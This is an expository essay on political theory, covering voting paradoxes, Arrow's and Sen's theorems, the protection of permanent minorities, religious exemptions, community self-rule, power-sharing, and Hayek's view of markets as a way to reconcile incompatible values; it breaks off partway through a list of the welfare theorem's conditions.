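If the members vote on the policies two at a time, S beats F by 66 votes to 33, because the secularists and the church party both prefer S. F beats C by the same margin, because the secularists and the school-choice party prefer F. But C also beats S by that margin, because the school-choice party and the church party prefer C. Each member's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

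Whatever the legislature chooses, two thirds of its members would prefer something else. In practice the result depends on the order of the votes. Suppose the chair puts two policies to the vote and then puts the winner against the remaining one:

| First vote | Policy held back | Result if members vote sincerely | Result if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| S against F | C | C | F |
| F against C | S | S | C |
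| C against S | F | F | S |

If members vote sincerely, the policy that the chair saves for the final vote always wins. A chair from the church party therefore starts with S against F, which S wins, and then puts S against C, which C wins.

Members who see this coming can vote differently. The secularists know that if S wins the first round, it will lose to C, which they like least. So they vote for F, their second choice. F wins the first round with the school-choice party's support and then defeats C. But the chair still has power over the outcome. If he expects members to look ahead, he can get C by starting with F against C.

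This power can be greater when policies differ along several dimensions. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that majority voting then usually has no stable winner, and that a suitable series of votes can lead from almost any policy to any other.

It is harder to say how often real electorates have circular preferences. If every possible combination of rankings were equally likely, cycles would be common in large electorates. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. Real voters do not rank policies at random, so the school example shows that cycles can happen but is not evidence that legislatures usually face them.

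### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether another rule could avoid the problem. He listed conditions that a good rule should meet and proved that no rule can meet them all when there are more than two options. The modern statement of the theorem has five conditions, and each has a particular meaning when the voters hold incompatible values.

Unrestricted domain requires the rule to accept any combination of rankings. This condition comes closest to neutrality between value systems, because it forbids dismissing any ranking as unreasonable, which Rawls does with some doctrines.

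Social ordering requires the result to be a ranking from better to worse, possibly with ties but without cycles. The economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow was applying to groups a standard of rationality meant for individuals. Arrow answered that without a consistent ranking, the choice may depend on the steps taken to reach it, as the school votes show. People with incompatible values may not need to agree on what is best, but they have reason to object if a chair can choose the winner.

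The weak Pareto principle requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking places it higher. This can be a problem when people agree for incompatible reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chances. Two rival churches might likewise support a religious test for public office, each expecting to write the test. Amartya Sen also showed that the principle can conflict with letting each person decide certain private matters alone.

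Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the group's ranking of any two options to depend only on how people rank those two. For example, the group's ranking of secular schools and church schools cannot depend on anyone's opinion of funding all schools. The voting rule therefore cannot take into account how many other options a voter places between the two, which might indicate how strongly the voter prefers one to the other.

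The Borda count uses this clue. With four options, it gives four points for a first place, three for a second and so on. It always produces a ranking, but it violates independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 15 voters in which one option beats another by 52 points to 51. One voter who prefers the losing option then moves it to first place on her ballot and the other to last. Her preference between the two hasn't changed, but the losing option now wins by 52 to 51. Voters can exploit this by ranking a strong rival last, whatever they really think of it.

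Non-dictatorship forbids a rule under which the group always adopts one particular person's strict preferences, whatever everyone else wants. This condition is weak because it protects voters against a single ruler but doesn't protect a minority that the same majority outvotes on every question.

Pairwise majority voting meets all the conditions except social ordering, and the Borda count meets all except independence. Anyone who picks a voting rule therefore has to decide which condition to give up. That decision can't be fully neutral, because Arrow called the conditions "value judgments" and the choice between them may change who wins.

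The political scientist William Riker took the theorem to show that there is no coherent "will of the people" for democracy to carry out. Sen drew the milder conclusion that rankings contain too little information. Riker's conclusion damages a government's claim to speak for a single popular will. It is less of a problem for a legislature that claims only to have settled a dispute by fair rules, because people can live under a decision without believing it expresses what they collectively want. But the legislature still has to explain why its agenda-setting rules are fair.

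### When there is a middle to meet in

One way around the theorem is to give up unrestricted domain, because some patterns of preference never produce cycles. The best known is single-peaked preferences, where the options can be arranged on one line, the same for everyone, so that each voter has a favourite point and likes other options less the further they are from it in either direction. Tax rates are a standard example, since a voter who wants a 30 per cent rate will usually prefer 35 to 40. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting always yields a consistent ranking, and the median voter's favourite wins.

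The school policies could fit this pattern if everyone cared only about how much public money goes to the official church's schools. The line would run from S, where those schools get nothing, through F, where they get a share, to C, where they get everything. The rankings of the secularists and the school-choice party already fit. If the church party ranked the policies C > F > S, its ranking would fit too, and F would beat both S and C.

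F is the middle option for the side that compares shares of money, but the church party ranks it last. In its view, a state that funds all creeds alike declares them equally good, which is worse than staying silent. No reordering of the policies along a line makes these preferences single-peaked, as Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, invites readers to check for the same pattern of rankings. If preferences are single-peaked, the middle option cannot be anyone's last choice, but here each of the three policies is some group's last choice.

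Some clashes of values do have a median position. One exists in a vote on the latest week at which the law permits abortion, because most people who want a total ban will prefer an early limit to a late one. Some theorists also suggest that discussion can lead people to view a question along one shared dimension, even if they still disagree about the best point on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experimental evidence that this sometimes happens. But people with different value systems often disagree about which dimension matters. The church party would have to give up much of its case before the vote began in order to agree that school funding is a question of fair shares.

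### The same losers every time

One advantage of cycles, which the political scientist Nicholas Miller pointed out in 1983, is that nobody loses for good, because another majority could still overturn the result. A society split into two fixed blocs has no cycles, so the smaller bloc can't hope for this.

Suppose 100 citizens vote on ten issues and every vote ends 60 to 40. If the same 60 people vote together each time, the other 40 lose on all ten issues.

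The same citizens could instead form five groups of 20, with three groups in the majority on each issue and two losing. There are ten ways to pick two groups out of five, so if each pair loses once, every group wins six issues and loses four. Both societies have 40 disappointments on each issue and 400 altogether, but in the divided society the same 40 people suffer all of them.

Both societies follow majority rule and meet May's conditions. The conditions apply to each vote separately, so a society can meet them even when the same people keep losing.

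James Madison, who had opposed public support for religion in Virginia, proposed a remedy for faction in *Federalist 10*, an essay of November 1787 defending the new American constitution. *Federalist 10* defines a faction as a group, whether a majority or a minority, united by a passion or interest that conflicts with other citizens' rights or the community's lasting interests. Madison argued that nobody may be judge in his own cause, yet legislators constantly decide matters in which they are parties. His answer was a large republic: "Extend the sphere, and you take in a greater variety of parties and interests". A small society is likely to have few parties, so one of them may well hold a majority. In a large one, a majority with a common motive for oppression is less likely to exist and would find it harder to act together. Madison applied this to religion as well as property. A sect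 might take over one state, but the variety of sects across the union would keep it from spreading further.

This works by making the first society in the example more like the second, which requires many groups that ally differently from issue to issue. Size doesn't help if 60 per cent of a large country belongs to one church and votes accordingly. Even where this works, a community that forms a majority in its own small state can become a hopeless minority in the larger one, and the obstacles slow down just majorities as well as unjust ones.

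Proportional representation gives parties seats in proportion to their votes. A minority of 40 per cent spread evenly across the country, which might otherwise lose in every district, gets about 40 seats in 100, so its members can speak, sit on committees and question ministers. But a bloc with the other 60 seats still outvotes them, and the system changes outcomes only where no bloc has a majority. If three parties hold 48, 42 and 10 seats, the smallest can form a majority with either of the others, so it may get far more than a tenth of what it wants. Voters then learn only after the election which promises their party gave up in coalition talks.

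Vote trading lets the strength of legislators' preferences affect the outcome. Suppose one group in a legislature cares intensely about a religious holiday, another cares intensely about an exemption from military service, and every other group is mildly opposed to both. Each proposal would lose by itself. If the two groups support each other's proposals and together have a majority, both pass. The other groups then get two measures they opposed, through a trade they never agreed to. Trading also can't help a minority of 40 against a disciplined bloc of 60 that doesn't need its votes. A legislator who believes that abortion is killing may refuse to trade his vote on it for anything.

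### Votes to save up

Storable votes give a permanent minority a chance to influence some decisions even when nobody wants to trade votes with it. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman 2005) analyses a system in which each voter receives a stock of votes to use across a series of yes-or-no decisions. Voters can spread their votes evenly or save them for the issues they care about most.

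Suppose everyone in the same fixed blocs of 60 and 40 gets ten votes to distribute across the ten issues. If both blocs spread their votes evenly, the majority still wins every issue by 60 to 40. But if the minority puts all 400 of its votes on school funding, the majority needs more than 400 of its 600 votes to win that issue, which leaves fewer than 200 for the other nine. If the majority cares only mildly about schools, it will probably let the minority win that issue.

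Casella and colleagues derive this result. The minority wins occasionally, and only if its preference is strong and the majority's is weak. The published version reports that the frequency of minority victories and the payoffs to both sides in their laboratory experiments matched the theory.

In *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008) tested a simpler version, in which voters get one bonus vote on top of their regular votes. During the 2006 student elections at Columbia University, they asked voters to rank the contests by importance and say where they would cast a bonus vote if they had one. They then resampled the responses to estimate what the bonus vote would have done. When the minority felt particularly strongly, it had a 15 to 30 per cent chance of winning at least one contest. When it won, total welfare had an 85 to 95 per cent chance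 of rising. The effect was smaller and less reliable when both sides felt equally strongly, which is the usual situation in a serious conflict of values.

*Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (Casella and Sanchez, 2019) later compared storable votes with quadratic voting, in which the cost of votes rises with the square of their number, so three votes on one issue cost nine times as much as one. Casella and Sanchez asked two samples of Californians about four initiatives prepared for the state's 2016 ballot, then simulated 10,000 sets of elections from each sample. Both systems gave minorities some victories and produced higher expected welfare than majority voting, with more minority victories and higher welfare under quadratic voting.

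These results come from simulations, and in a real election campaigners would tell supporters how to use their votes. The organisers also have to choose which issues go into the bundle, and they could add a frightening proposal to make the minority waste its votes. The measure of success is disputable too, because saying that total welfare rose requires adding up different people's intensities, which Arrow thought meaningless. And strong feelings are not always a good reason to let a minority win, since storable votes that could help 40 devout citizens keep their schools open could also help them close somebody else's.

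### Why the losers might owe the result respect

In *Five to Four* (2014), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron lists three common defences of majority decision: it is efficient, it tends to find the right answer, and it respects political equality. Efficiency is not enough, because tossing a coin is quicker. The claim about right answers rests on results such as Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that there is a correct answer and that voters are better than chance at finding it. People with different value systems may dispute both assumptions. Waldron's own case relies mainly on equality.

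Waldron starts from the fact that people need a common decision but disagree in good faith about what it should be. A citizen who has lost a vote asks why she should accept the result. Repeating that the winners are right won't satisfy her, because she disagrees, but they can tell her that the procedure gave her view as much weight as it could while giving everyone else's the same. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes Waldron's conclusion that weighting votes equally is "a way of respecting persons", and so more than a useful technique for getting people to act together. A Hobbesian sovereign could also settle the dispute, but he would not have to treat her opinion as equal to anyone's.

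Waldron also thinks people are too quick to complain of majority tyranny. He distinguishes those who lose a vote from those whose rights the vote is about. Men and women vote on both sides of abortion, so a defeat for one side is not simply a defeat for women or for men. He thinks the serious danger arises when the people who lose are also the people whose rights are at issue, as when white legislators vote for white privilege and black legislators lose. By this test, the members of a small church who vote against closing their own schools and lose have a much stronger complaint than citizens who merely wanted a different school policy. He accepts that his defence applies only where most people take minority rights seriously.

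The political philosopher Thomas Christiano makes a related argument in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He holds that society must treat people as equals in a way they can see for themselves. Since everyone's idea of justice tends to reflect their own experience and interests, a group that imposes its idea on the rest appears to put its judgement above theirs. People can recognise an equal vote as equal treatment even while they disagree about everything else. For the same reason, a majority may not take away the vote or the basic liberties, and its authority weakens when the same minority loses again and again, because those people can no longer see the system as treating them as equals.

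Christiano's argument therefore handles the fixed bloc of 60 better than Waldron's. But both start from a moral claim about equality, so their defences are neutral only in Patten's downstream sense. Someone who believes no vote can release a nation from its duty to God may accept that his fellow citizens respected him and still think they had no right to decide the matter.

Handing such questions to judges doesn't avoid majority rule. Waldron points out that the US Supreme Court struck down part of a campaign finance law in *Citizens United* by five votes to four, after the House had passed the law by 240 to 189 and the Senate by 60 to 40. He finds it hard to explain why a bare majority should decide in a court, because unelected judges cannot claim, as citizens can, that fairness entitles each of them to an equal say. Madison complained that a majority is judge in its own cause. Waldron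 replies that somebody must have the last word, and whoever has it will be ruling on their own view.

### Who votes, and on what

All these arguments start from a fixed set of voters and options. So does Arrow's framework, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his problem arises only once somebody has fixed both. In a dispute about values, the choice of who votes and on which options may determine the result.

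Whoever drafts the ballot can pick the winner among the three school policies by leaving one out. Without F, church schools win. Without C, secular schools win, and without S, funding for all wins. Each is a fair vote between two options, with a majority of two to one.

The choice of voters matters in the same way. Suppose a country has 100 people, 30 of them in one province, and that 24 people in the province and 14 elsewhere want church schools. Church schools win by 24 to 6 if only the province votes, but lose by 62 to 38 if the whole country does. Either vote would treat all participants equally, and May's theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

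Waldron can reply that citizens in a democracy can vote to change the electoral system, the voting age or the powers of a province. This is a good answer to people who accept the existing electorate and want to improve it, but a poor one to people in the province who deny that the rest of the country should have a say in their schools. Putting that question to a vote would also require choosing an electorate, and the province would probably vote differently from the country as a whole.

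## Dividing the decisions: private rights, self-rule and power-sharing

The province and the rest of the country could also each run their own schools instead of trying to decide together. People with incompatible value systems can divide decisions this way, so that fewer questions need one answer for everybody.

After the Reformation, the Holy Roman Empire divided up decisions about religion. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 let each prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory, and subjects who disliked his choice could sell their property and leave. The Peace of Westphalia in 1648 let many dissenters worship at home whatever their ruler's faith. When a religious question came before the imperial parliament, Catholics and Protestants could meet separately, and nothing passed unless both bodies agreed. Modern theories use the same devices: private rights, self-rule for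 groups, and shared government with vetoes.

Whichever device people use, somebody must decide where to draw the boundary between spheres, which effects across it count as harm, and who protects children and dissenters inside a group. At Augsburg the princes recognised two faiths but left out the Calvinists. They also gave rulers far more freedom of conscience than they gave peasants.

### Toleration and private rights

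Religious toleration is the historical model for individual rights. To tolerate a practice is to leave it alone despite objecting to it. McGraw's *A Moral Defense of Smith-RFRA* adopts Preston King's description of toleration as a balance of "competing objections". A Calvinist may think the Catholic Mass is idolatrous and also think it wrong to stop people worshipping as they believe they must. If her second objection is stronger, she tolerates the Mass and can still think it idolatrous.

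The philosopher Bernard Williams found toleration puzzling, because people only need it for what they find intolerable. McGraw replies that an act can be wrong without being intolerable. Most Americans think adultery is wrong, but the law generally doesn't punish civilians for it. The armed forces may prosecute it if a commander judges that it has damaged a unit. Hardly anyone would tolerate a religion that sacrificed infants. In each case people weigh one objection against another, and those with different value systems will often weigh them differently.

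A legal right takes some of that weighing away from the majority. The economist Amartya Sen opens *The impossibility of a Paretian liberal* (1970) with the example of someone who prefers pink walls to white. He says society should let her have pink walls even if most people would rather they were white. He then shows that even a very small private sphere can conflict with a principle that seems almost impossible to reject.

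### The prude, the lewd and the book

Sen imagines one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, one prudish and one lewd. There are three possible outcomes: the prude reads it (P), the lewd man reads it (L), or nobody does (N).

- The prude ranks them N > P > L. He would like nobody to read the book, but he would sooner read it himself than let it corrupt the lewd.
- The lewd ranks them P > L > N. He would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy the prude's discomfort even more.

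Suppose society ranks the outcomes by two principles. A liberal principle lets each man decide whether he himself reads the book, when the only alternative is that nobody does. The weak Pareto principle, one of Arrow's conditions, puts one outcome above another if everyone prefers it. The contradiction takes three steps:

1. Between P and N, only the prude's reading is at stake. He prefers N, so N ranks above P.
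2. Between L and N, only the lewd's reading is at stake. He prefers L, so L ranks above N.
3. Both men prefer P to L, so P ranks above L.

Society therefore ranks P above L, L above N and N above P. Whichever outcome it picks, one of the two principles requires it to rank another outcome higher. Sen's theorem shows that no rule can accept every possible set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences and also give even two people the final say over one pair of options each.

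The problem can arise even when the men aren't fighting over the same object. Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, restates it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with four options. Person A has the right to choose between X and Y, and person B between Z and W. A ranks them W > X > Y > Z, and B ranks them Y > Z > W > X. Both prefer W to X and Y to Z. A uses his right to put X above Y, and B uses his to put Z above W, so the combined ranking is the cycle W > X > Y > Z > W.

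The problem comes from preferences about other people's lives. If the prude cared only about his own reading and the lewd only about his, they would not both prefer P to L. One solution is to ignore what each man wants the other to read. That may be reasonable for a book, but many value systems consist largely of convictions about how other people should live. The supporters of an official church, for example, care about what the whole nation does. If society discards such preferences, it protects private choice by ignoring what one side cares about most.

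Nozick responds by denying that rights belong in a social ranking. If he has a right to live in Massachusetts and does so, outcomes in which he lives in New York are no longer available for society to rank. In the book example, the prude declines the book, the lewd reads it, and the result is L, although both men prefer P. Nozick accepts such results. The two could still sign a contract under which the prude reads the book and the lewd doesn't, but somebody would then have to check that the prude was really reading, which would intrude on the privacy his right is meant to protect.

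### When somebody else's choice counts as harm

Hillinger and Lapham thought Sen had misdescribed liberalism, which in their view has no general presumption in favour of a person's freedom when his choice affects other people's welfare. On their account, the prude is unhappy about the lewd's reading, so no liberal principle applies and the paradox disappears. In a 1971 reply under the same title, Sen answered that such a liberalism would defend a person's freedom only as long as nobody objected. It would not protect a minority whose books, clothes or opinions upset the majority.

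Sen is right, and his answer also shows that a private sphere requires some definition of harm. Liberals usually count a broken arm as harm and discount disgust. That distinction is harder to defend to someone who believes that God punishes whole nations for blasphemy, because he thinks his neighbour's blasphemy endangers him as much as a fire next door would. A judge who dismisses that danger may have excellent reasons, but she is taking a position on what God does.

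### One drug law and two faiths

The American case *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990) concerned a law that burdened some faiths much more than others without mentioning religion. A private drug rehabilitation organisation in Oregon dismissed Alfred Smith and Galen Black, members of the Native American Church, for taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus that is the church's sacrament. Oregon banned peyote for everyone, and it refused them unemployment benefits because they had lost their jobs through misconduct.

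The Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three. McGraw summarises the rule as holding that a law that doesn't aim to disadvantage religion is constitutional even if it significantly burdens a religious practice. The Oregon ban's justification may well have been neutral, since the usual reasons for banning drugs don't depend on which faith is better. But its effects were very unequal, because it took away the church members' central rite while most Oregonians had never heard of the drug.

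Congress responded with the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which passed the Senate by 97 votes to 3. Under the Act, the government may substantially burden a person's religious practice only if the burden serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive way to serve that interest. In 1997 the Court held that Congress could not impose this test on the states, so the Act now limits only the federal government.

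The case for exemptions is that general laws tend to fit the habits of the people who write them. During Prohibition, Congress exempted sacramental wine, which millions of voters used. Oregon made no exception for peyote until after Smith and Black had lost their case. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the Court's opinion, admitted that leaving exemptions to legislatures would put small religions at a disadvantage, but he considered this unavoidable in a democracy. McGraw disagrees. He thinks a liberal state aspires to neutrality without ever achieving it, and should therefore reduce the unequal burdens its laws impose, a policy he calls "substantive neutrality".

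Scalia's main objection was that people would obey only the laws their consciences approved of, and judges would have to weigh the importance of religious practices against that of laws. The Act does require this sort of judgement, because courts must decide which burdens are substantial and which interests are compelling. Exemptions also make the law treat large and small faiths more equally, but they create an inequality between believers and unbelievers. A church member can ask for an exemption under the Act, but somebody who takes peyote because of a secular philosophy cannot.

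An exemption may also burden other people. In 2014 the Court used the Act to let the owners of Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, exclude certain contraceptives from their employees' health insurance because the owners believed these could cause abortions. The majority said the government could provide the cover in other ways. McGraw defends the Act against critics who think it unfair to third parties, and argues that no principle can resolve these conflicts without some loss. That is true, but an exemption that takes a benefit from employees who reject their employer's religion needs a much stronger justification than the exemption for peyote, which has very little effect on the neighbours.

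### Communities that people can leave

Self-rule gives the decision to a group. Nozick's "framework for utopia" is the most thorough version. Anyone may found a community on any plan and try to attract members, and people can try out communities, change them, or leave for others. Monks, communists and libertines can each have their own, but a community lasts only if people choose to live in it. A central authority, which Nozick identifies with his minimal state, stops communities from invading one another, settles their disputes and enforces the right to leave.

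Communities within the libertarian framework don't have to be libertarian themselves. They may ban books, regulate sex or require members to share all property. A member of a commune can't demand to keep his wages and stay, because a commune that allowed this would be a different kind of community.

Nozick divides utopians into three types. "Existential" utopians want their community to exist for those who choose it, "missionary" utopians want to persuade everyone to join, and "imperialistic" utopians would force everyone to join. The framework suits the first group and is acceptable to the second, but Nozick admits that it will disappoint the third. In the dispute over an official church, supporters who would be content with a devout town of their own could accept the framework, but those who think the whole nation owes God public worship could not, even if they don't want to force anyone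 to attend.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas applies a similar idea to cultural and religious minorities. In *The Liberal Archipelago*, he describes a free society as a set of competing and overlapping jurisdictions, with no hierarchy of authorities above them. Norton (2003), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains how far this departs from other liberal theories of minority rights. Many liberals would give minorities special rights to protect their culture but require them to respect their members' liberties. Kukathas would give them no special rights but would let them govern themselves illiberally as long as members may leave.

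Kukathas defends this by ranking freedom of conscience above autonomy, the capacity to examine and choose one's own way of life. His example, which Norton recounts, is a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his district and has hardly any means of evaluating his beliefs. But the fisherman is comfortable, he has family and friends, he takes pride in his skill, and his religion gives his life meaning. Kukathas suggests that it may be in the fisherman's interest not to have his beliefs challenged. This is a fair reply to liberals who would educate him at the expense of his contentment, but it is weaker when applied to his daughter, who may want a different life and not know that one exists.

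Kukathas's theory therefore depends on what people need in order to leave. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share his aim of protecting conscience but argue that people need the capabilities that make leaving possible, as well as freedom from force. A woman with no money, schooling or friends outside her community may have the right to leave but nowhere to sleep if she does. Kukathas acknowledges some of this in *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), where he says that the right depends on the group, the society outside it and the person's role and status. But a state that pays for refuges and schools to make exit possible is more active than his archipelago seems to allow.

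The surrounding society can also block people's way out. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes a hypothetical association whose members all shun one family on racial grounds, and also shun any white neighbour who refuses to join in. Each member is only exercising an individual's right to choose his company, but together they produce a stable order resembling apartheid, which the family has no practical way to escape.

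Children are the hardest case, because they haven't chosen their community. Nozick says somebody must ensure that they learn about the range of alternatives in the world. He recognizes that a strict community may not want its young people to hear about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away, but he leaves the conflict unresolved. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* adds that isolated parents could leave children ignorant of other ways of life and unable to function in them.

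In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, about two years before the law allowed. Justice William Douglas objected that nobody had asked most of the children. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Court sided with religious parents in Maryland who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters. In such cases, the government either strengthens the community's hold on its next generation by backing the parents or weakens it by backing the school. The decision can't wait until the child is an adult, because the schooling will be over by then.

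### Governing together

Groups that live in the same streets, or share an army and a budget, can't separate completely. The Dutch-born political scientist Arend Lijphart proposed that they govern together. Bogaards, Helms and Lijphart, in *The Importance of Consociationalism for Twenty-First Century Politics and Political Science*, list the four principles of his "consociational" democracy:

- Grand coalition: leaders of all the main groups sit in government.
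- Proportionality: each group gets a share of seats and public posts that matches its size.
- Segmental autonomy: each group runs its own affairs, such as schools.
- Mutual veto: a group can block decisions that threaten its vital interests.

Power-sharing is meant for permanent minorities, which lose every vote under majority rule. Lijphart's *Constitutional Design for Divided Societies* (2004) recommends proportional elections, a parliamentary system and a cabinet with prescribed shares for ethnic groups or parties.

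His first model was the Netherlands. In 1917 the religious parties there won equal public funding for their schools, in a bargain that also gave all men the vote. For the next half-century Catholics, orthodox Protestants, socialists and liberals lived largely in separate "pillars", with their own newspapers, unions and broadcasters, while their leaders negotiated with each other. The church party in the last section's legislature ranked funding all schools alike last, but the Dutch religious parties could accept it because they mainly wanted control over their own children's education. The pillars weakened from the 1960s, and the parties were fighting over asylum when a coalition collapsed in June 2025, but equal school funding is still in the constitution. The Netherlands was rich and had not just fought a civil war, so we can't judge from its success how well power-sharing works between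 recent enemies.

The comparative evidence on that question is mixed. In a 2003 study, Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie examined 38 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998. They counted how many of four things each agreement divided between the former enemies: political power, territory, military power and economic resources. They found that peace was more likely to last when the agreement divided more of them. This is a correlation, and enemies who are ready for peace may also find it easier to agree to divide more.

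In *Ethnic Power Sharing* (2014), Donald Horowitz, Lijphart's best-known critic, counted 78 countries in Asia, Africa, the Middle East, eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union and the Caribbean that had at least one serious ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010. Only about 20 adopted any form of power-sharing in central government, even though he included countries with a single power-sharing device and excluded only narrow categories, such as deals meant to be temporary. Nine arrangements proved durable, and between four and six achieved a reasonable degree of sustained power-sharing. The parties never implemented some of the others, including Rwanda's 1993 agreement, which gave way to genocide.

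These figures show that power-sharing is rare and fragile, but they can't show that another system would have done better in the same countries. Horowitz explains that majorities want majority rule and usually accept vetoes only when they are temporarily weak, often after long violence. Power-sharing is therefore tried in many of the most difficult cases.

Northern Ireland has one of the more successful power-sharing arrangements. About 3,500 people died in three decades of conflict before the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, and political killings have been rare since. Ceasefires began before the agreement, so its institutions don't explain all of the decline. A unionist and a nationalist have to head the government jointly, and either side can bring it down by withdrawing. The region had no functioning executive for roughly two fifths of the time between December 1999 and February 2024, when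 the latest boycott ended. The restored government was still in office in 2025.

The veto has also blocked measures outside the dispute it was designed for. In 2015 a narrow majority of the assembly voted for same-sex marriage, but the Democratic Unionist Party blocked it with the veto, which was meant to protect each community. The British parliament changed the law in 2019, while the assembly was not sitting. Members who call themselves neither unionist nor nationalist also complain that when a measure needs support from both communities, their votes count towards the total but not towards either community's share.

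Bosnia's constitution draws the boundary much more rigidly. The Dayton agreement of 1995, which ended a war that killed about 100,000 people, created a presidency of one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb, so Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that this was discrimination, but the rule was still in place sixteen years later. Large-scale war has not returned, though the state depends on an international High Representative who can impose laws. In February 2025 a Bosnian court sentenced Milorad Dodik, president of the Serb-run half of the country, to a year in prison for defying the High Representative.

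In Lebanon, by custom, the president is a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. The country has held no official census since 1932, partly because new figures would reopen the argument about how to divide power among the sects. Religious courts control marriage and divorce, and couples who want a civil wedding usually travel abroad. The system broke down in civil war from 1975 to 1990. Parliament left the presidency vacant for over two years before electing Joseph Aoun in January 2025.

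### Do vetoes keep the division alive?

Horowitz argues that vetoes produce deadlock on the questions that the agreement was supposed to settle. The majority comes to resent a system that it accepted when it was weak, while the minority won't give up its protection. Many writers suggest power-sharing as a temporary way to calm a conflict, but Horowitz remarks that nobody has yet found a way out of it. He also thinks that leaders with a guaranteed share of power have little reason to appeal to voters outside their own group. He favors rules that reward politicians who do, such as Nigeria's requirement that a winning presidential candidate have support spread across two thirds of the states.

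Lijphart took up this criticism in *The Wave of Power-Sharing Democracy*. Brown's notes on that essay list it alongside the complaints that grand coalitions leave no strong opposition and that they end in deadlock, as in Cyprus in 1963. Lijphart replies that parties want to be in government and have to compromise to enter a coalition and stay in it. He also argues, in *Constitutional Design for Divided Societies*, that only power-sharing can accommodate the demands of groups in deeply divided societies. *A reply to the critics* quotes his view that power-sharing "worked quite well" in Lebanon from 1943 to 1975.

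That description is generous, since the period included a short civil war in 1958 that brought in American troops. The reply about coalitions works only if parties lose something by refusing to compromise. In Northern Ireland, a party that walks out can stop the others from governing, so it has less to lose. Horowitz openly describes problems with his own alternative. Malaysia's coalition of Malay, Chinese and Indian parties began because moderate politicians needed one another's voters. Over time, the Malay leadership redrew constituencies in its favour, and the other partners lost much of their influence.

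The Dutch pillars show that power-sharing doesn't have to preserve a division for ever. Dutch parties won seats in proportion to their votes, and the constitution reserved no office for a Catholic or a Protestant, so when voters stopped thinking of themselves in those terms, the parties had to change. Lebanon, by contrast, reserves the presidency for a Maronite, even if voters stop thinking of themselves in sectarian terms. Lijphart prefers rules that let groups define themselves through elections to rules that name the groups in advance.

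## Markets: exchange without agreement on ends

A buyer and a seller only have to agree on a price, whereas a power-sharing government can't act until leaders who distrust each other agree on a policy. A Catholic baker can sell bread to an atheist without approving of how the atheist lives, and nobody else has to vote on the sale. Many defenders of markets therefore think that trade reconciles people with incompatible value systems better than any parliament can.

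### The London exchange and Hayek's market order

Voltaire made an early version of this argument in *Letters on the English*, which he wrote after living in England in the 1720s. He describes Jews, Muslims and Christians at the Royal Exchange in London dealing with one another as if they shared a religion, and giving "the name of infidel to none but bankrupts". A Presbyterian there trusts an Anabaptist and an Anglican relies on a Quaker's word, although most of their preachers detest one another.

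Voltaire credited England's peace to its many religions as well as to trade. He thought that a single religion might have made the government arbitrary and that two would have cut each other's throats. This is close to Madison's argument in *Federalist 10*. The Voltaire Foundation's *Religion in eighteenth-century England* explains that England also had an official church headed by the monarch, and the Independent Institute notes that laws against nonconformists and atheists were still in force. A merchant might trust a Quaker with a cargo, but the law kept Quakers out of public office. The exchange let members of rival churches do business without settling what the state owed to each church. The traders also shared some values, since they all condemned people who did not pay their debts.

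The economist and philosopher Friedrich Hayek developed the idea into a general theory in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1982). A household or a firm is an economy in the strict sense, because somebody allocates its resources according to one ranking of ends. A market connects many households and firms, each with its own ranking, but has no overall ranking. Hayek called this kind of order a "catallaxy", from a Greek verb meaning both "to exchange" and "to change from enemy into friend".

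On Hayek's account, exchange requires only that people recognise who owns what and how owners can transfer their property by consent. Neither party needs to know what the other wants the goods for, and the more their needs differ, the more likely both are to gain. Suppose a Methodist family owns a paper mill and sells paper to a publisher of atheist pamphlets. The publisher can print his pamphlets, and the family spends the profit on a chapel. Hayek accepts that people will sometimes help to achieve ends they would condemn if they knew about them. He considers this a strength, because if people could cooperate only when they shared purposes, those with different aims would be enemies fighting over the same resources. He also denies that the argument depends on selfishness, since missionaries have to buy supplies too.

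This is the strongest argument for markets as mediators. If a country voted on what its printers should produce, it might get only pamphlets or only hymn books, but a market can supply both, and buyers don't have to justify their choices publicly. However, Hayek thinks a market can't meet the most important needs first, because its members have no common ranking of needs. He also holds that the resulting distribution is neither just nor unjust, since justice is a quality of human conduct and nobody decided the distribution.

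### What the first welfare theorem promises

Economists have a more exact result, the first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in its modern form in 1951. It holds that under certain conditions, trade in competitive markets leads to an outcome in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Economists call such an outcome Pareto efficient. The usual conditions are:

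- Everything that people care about has an owner and a price.
- No buyer or seller is big enough to influence prices.
- People know what they are buying and selling.
- There are no externalities, meaning effects of a choice on people who took no part in it.
- Everyone would always like a little more of something.

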